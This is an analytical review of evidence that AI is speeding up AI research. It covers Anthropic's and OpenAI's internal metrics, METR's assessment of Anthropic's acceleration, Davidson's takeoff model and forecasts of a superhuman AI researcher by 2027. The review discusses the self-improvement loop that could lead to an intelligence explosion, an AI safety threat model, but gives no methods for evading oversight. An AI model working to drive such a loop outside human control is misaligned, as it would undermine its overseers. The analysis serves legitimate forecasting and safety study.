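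Data from other companies suggest that writing more code leads to a much smaller increase in finished software. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, whom DeLong quotes in *Programmer "Productivity"*, reports that coders created or edited almost 300% more files but submitted only 150% more work for review and made only 30% more full software releases. Downloads did not increase. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but bugs per developer, incidents per change and time spent on review all grew several times faster. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

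### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI R&D Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from 1% five months earlier. This measure is closer to the input Davidson's model requires than the share of code is, because it covers research as well as programming. If Claude had taken over 26% of the tasks that people used to do, the model's formula implies that research output would have risen to between 1.35 and about 2.5 times its earlier level.

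That condition may not hold. Suppose staff did the same 100 hours of work as before, and Claude did extra jobs that would have taken them another 35 hours and that they would never have done themselves. Claude would then lead 26% of the total without having freed anyone's time. The figure is also Anthropic's own, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. Experiments per person were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but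 the company also had far more computing power.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures.

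Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data, but METR still had to publish its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative.

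### From faster researchers to faster research

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Individual researchers' productivity could still have risen much more, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, the speed of research grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. By that rule, research goes about 1.7 times as fast when researchers are 2.5 times as productive, and they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

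Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of research are higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about fivefold. It also quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes. Redwood interprets this as a gain of about 40 times, which it finds very hard to believe. A true fourfold gain among Anthropic's staff would already have more than doubled the pace of research under Kwa's rule, but would have fallen far short of doubling it under Anthropic's estimate.

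## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of research range from about 3.5 to 40 times, so surveys of researchers cannot show whether AI progress has sped up. Measuring the pace directly can show this, but not the cause. Companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people, which speeds up progress in Davidson's model whether or not AI does any of the research.

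### Faster growth in investment

Investment has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. One forecaster re-ran the Full Takeoff Model with trends that Epoch AI had measured by the end of 2024. The computation in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, so effective compute was growing about 12 times a year. The original settings gave about 2.5 times. Changing only these growth rates moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. (The model gives 2040 at its standard settings, while 2043 was the median of the 10,000 random runs.)

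That shift could all have happened without AI doing more research. The forecaster kept Davidson's returns to research at 1.25 and assumed that research inputs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. Davidson had assumed that inputs grew about 20% a year. Higher returns could explain only part of the difference, because if inputs had grown only 20% a year, returns would have to be about 6, and Davidson's range stopped at 5.

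The forecaster's other change was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI R&D. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so this assumption affects the estimate of how much more compute full automation needs. Starting from 2.5% lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². This change alone moved full automation to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

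There is little evidence for the 2.5% figure. The forecaster thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, based on RE-Bench, an early METR test of GPT-4o and interviews with AI researchers, none of which measures a share of tasks. With 10%, a narrower gap and no slowdown in investment, the forecast was full automation by the end of 2026, which is now close. With 1%, a wider gap and slower growth, it was the mid-2030s.

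In the model's central scenario, AI could do more than 20% of AI R&D by the end of 2026, but progress barely sped up until AI could do more than 80%. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is close to that scenario. If METR's measurements are right, Anthropic's pace of progress is well ahead of the scenario's.

Revenue, which pays for much of the investment, has also grown faster each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of the faster growth comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

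### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest public summary of their method. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

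METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

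Unreleased models matter a good deal to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to believe, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

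When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would mean the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. METR also warns that the old rate may have been unusually slow, and that the best models now get nearly full marks on many of the benchmarks.

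Anthropic's own estimate was similar. The public version of its August Risk Report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because these estimates all depend on Anthropic's data, they support each other less than estimates from separate sources would.

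The evidence Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

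METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, because a pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same share would mean that AI alone makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

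Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other kinds of investment, such as faster hiring or more chips for experiments, could still explain some of it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first rose. If AI now causes most of the acceleration, either those factors have faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace has kept rising during the year.

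A new training method can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The fourth measure, from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because companies had not concentrated their training on that kind of task.

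*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, predicted that this boost would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large part of companies' computing budgets. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. The first reasoning models also cannot easily explain what METR found at Anthropic, because they appeared in late 2024, during METR's baseline period.

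Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, the rival explanation to Davidson's loop.

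A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an index. But AI could be contributing even if an index shows steady progress, because ideas get harder to find and progress might have slowed without AI's help.

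### Comparing Anthropic's 26% with its measured speed-up

If Claude does 26% of the tasks in Anthropic's AI R&D, Davidson's formula gives between 1.35 and 2.5 times as much research work. The rough calculation below, which is not from any of the sources cited here, converts this into a speed-up that can be compared with METR's.

Overall progress also depends on training compute. In the re-run, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, which is about 3.6 doublings. Two of those doublings come from bigger training runs and about 1.6 from better algorithms. Extra research work speeds up only the algorithmic progress.

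| Effect of AI doing 26% of the tasks | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research work | 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| Overall progress, if chips for experiments are no limit | 1.15 times | 1.65 times |
| Overall progress, if chips for experiments do not increase | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The last row uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with its power of 0.55. Even the highest figure for overall progress is slightly below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

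Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in her calculation, so labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

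She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Her guess for the uplift today is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which she finds reassuring, but METR's 2025 trial is a reason not to rely on such reports. Under Davidson's formula, a tenfold increase would require AI to do at least 54% of the tasks, about twice Anthropic's figure.

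The mismatch has several possible explanations. Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead, so its true share of the tasks may be higher than 26%. If some of Claude's work is extra work that people would never have done, its useful share would be lower. The index measures scores on well-specified tasks, where AI companies concentrate their training, and a rise in those scores may not correspond to an equal rise in effective compute.

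Claude led only 1% of the work five months before August, so its share was far below 26% for most of the year METR studied, which makes the mismatch worse. Either AI was already helping a great deal with work led by people, or it caused less of that year's acceleration than the 80% estimate for the present might suggest.

### Chips

There is much less evidence on the hardware half of the loop. Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is still very fast, but slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold.

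Chip sales are a poor measure of how much AI helps design chips. Sales depend on budgets and on how many chips factories can make, and Davidson's model includes a one-year delay between designing a chip and producing it. AI could therefore already be speeding up chip design without affecting sales. Chip design has had no outside assessment like METR's at Anthropic, so the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development currently comes from software.

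### Whether the loop can sustain itself

With computing power fixed and AI doing all the research, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they probably are. Forethought, a research organisation that also publishes Davidson's recent work, estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, midway between an estimate of eight months for training them and four for running them. The number of human researchers has grown more slowly than that, which implies returns above 1.

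Counting people leaves out the growing number of chips they use for experiments. If the extra chips produced much of the past progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve less than the historical ratio implies. Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally shows how much this could change the condition:

research work = (labour)^½ × (experiments)^½

Suppose better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers but doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Doubling labour then multiplies research work by only 1.4, and the returns to research would have to exceed 2 for the acceleration to continue. If better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, labour and experiments both double and the threshold is 1 again.

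Davidson's value of 1.25 is between these thresholds. It is high enough only if each doubling of software efficiency brings more than 0.6 of a doubling in the number of experiments the same chips can run. He got 1.25 by halving the 2.5 he calculated from image recognition, and 2.5 would exceed both thresholds. Forethought expects experiments to need less compute over time because better algorithms have reduced the compute they need in the past. It also acknowledges that each new generation of AI can take months to train, which would slow the loop even if returns were high.

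Some economists hold a stronger version of the objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how METR's findings bear on this and on the rest of the loop. He divides the loop into three stages:

- From more capable AI to more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did. About two years' worth of progress on the index produced far more extra labour than he would have expected.
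- From more labour to more total research effort. He thinks this is slightly stronger. Progress at Anthropic doubled while the growth of training compute did not speed up, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck views. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
- From more research effort to more capable AI. He thinks this is a bit stronger, because some of the recent gains probably came from AI progress becoming easier.

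Davidson had written in the first version of the post, six days earlier, that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. The softer wording seems right. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the objection concerns chips for experiments, and the revised version allows that these may have increased faster too. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case adding researchers without adding chips would not uncover them. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

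Davidson says METR's report, taken at face value, is a strong reason to expect full automation of AI R&D sooner. He thinks it is only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating after that, which he says "could still go either way".

Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, draw a stronger conclusion. Three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human research team in the world without AI.

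Some of their methods do not depend on the loop strengthening. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that reach a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 gives a median date of February 2027. The median is later if they also require a pace of 1.2 in May, because the pace in those runs rises more slowly than it typically does in runs selected only for their November pace.

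The February date depends heavily on METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. The straight-line forecast depends on it less, but it assumes that research skill will keep improving at the recent rate, and the benchmark gains at Anthropic are mostly on well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to bring their forecasts forward after such a large miss, but naming a particular month is too precise when the main evidence for the underlying estimate is still redacted.
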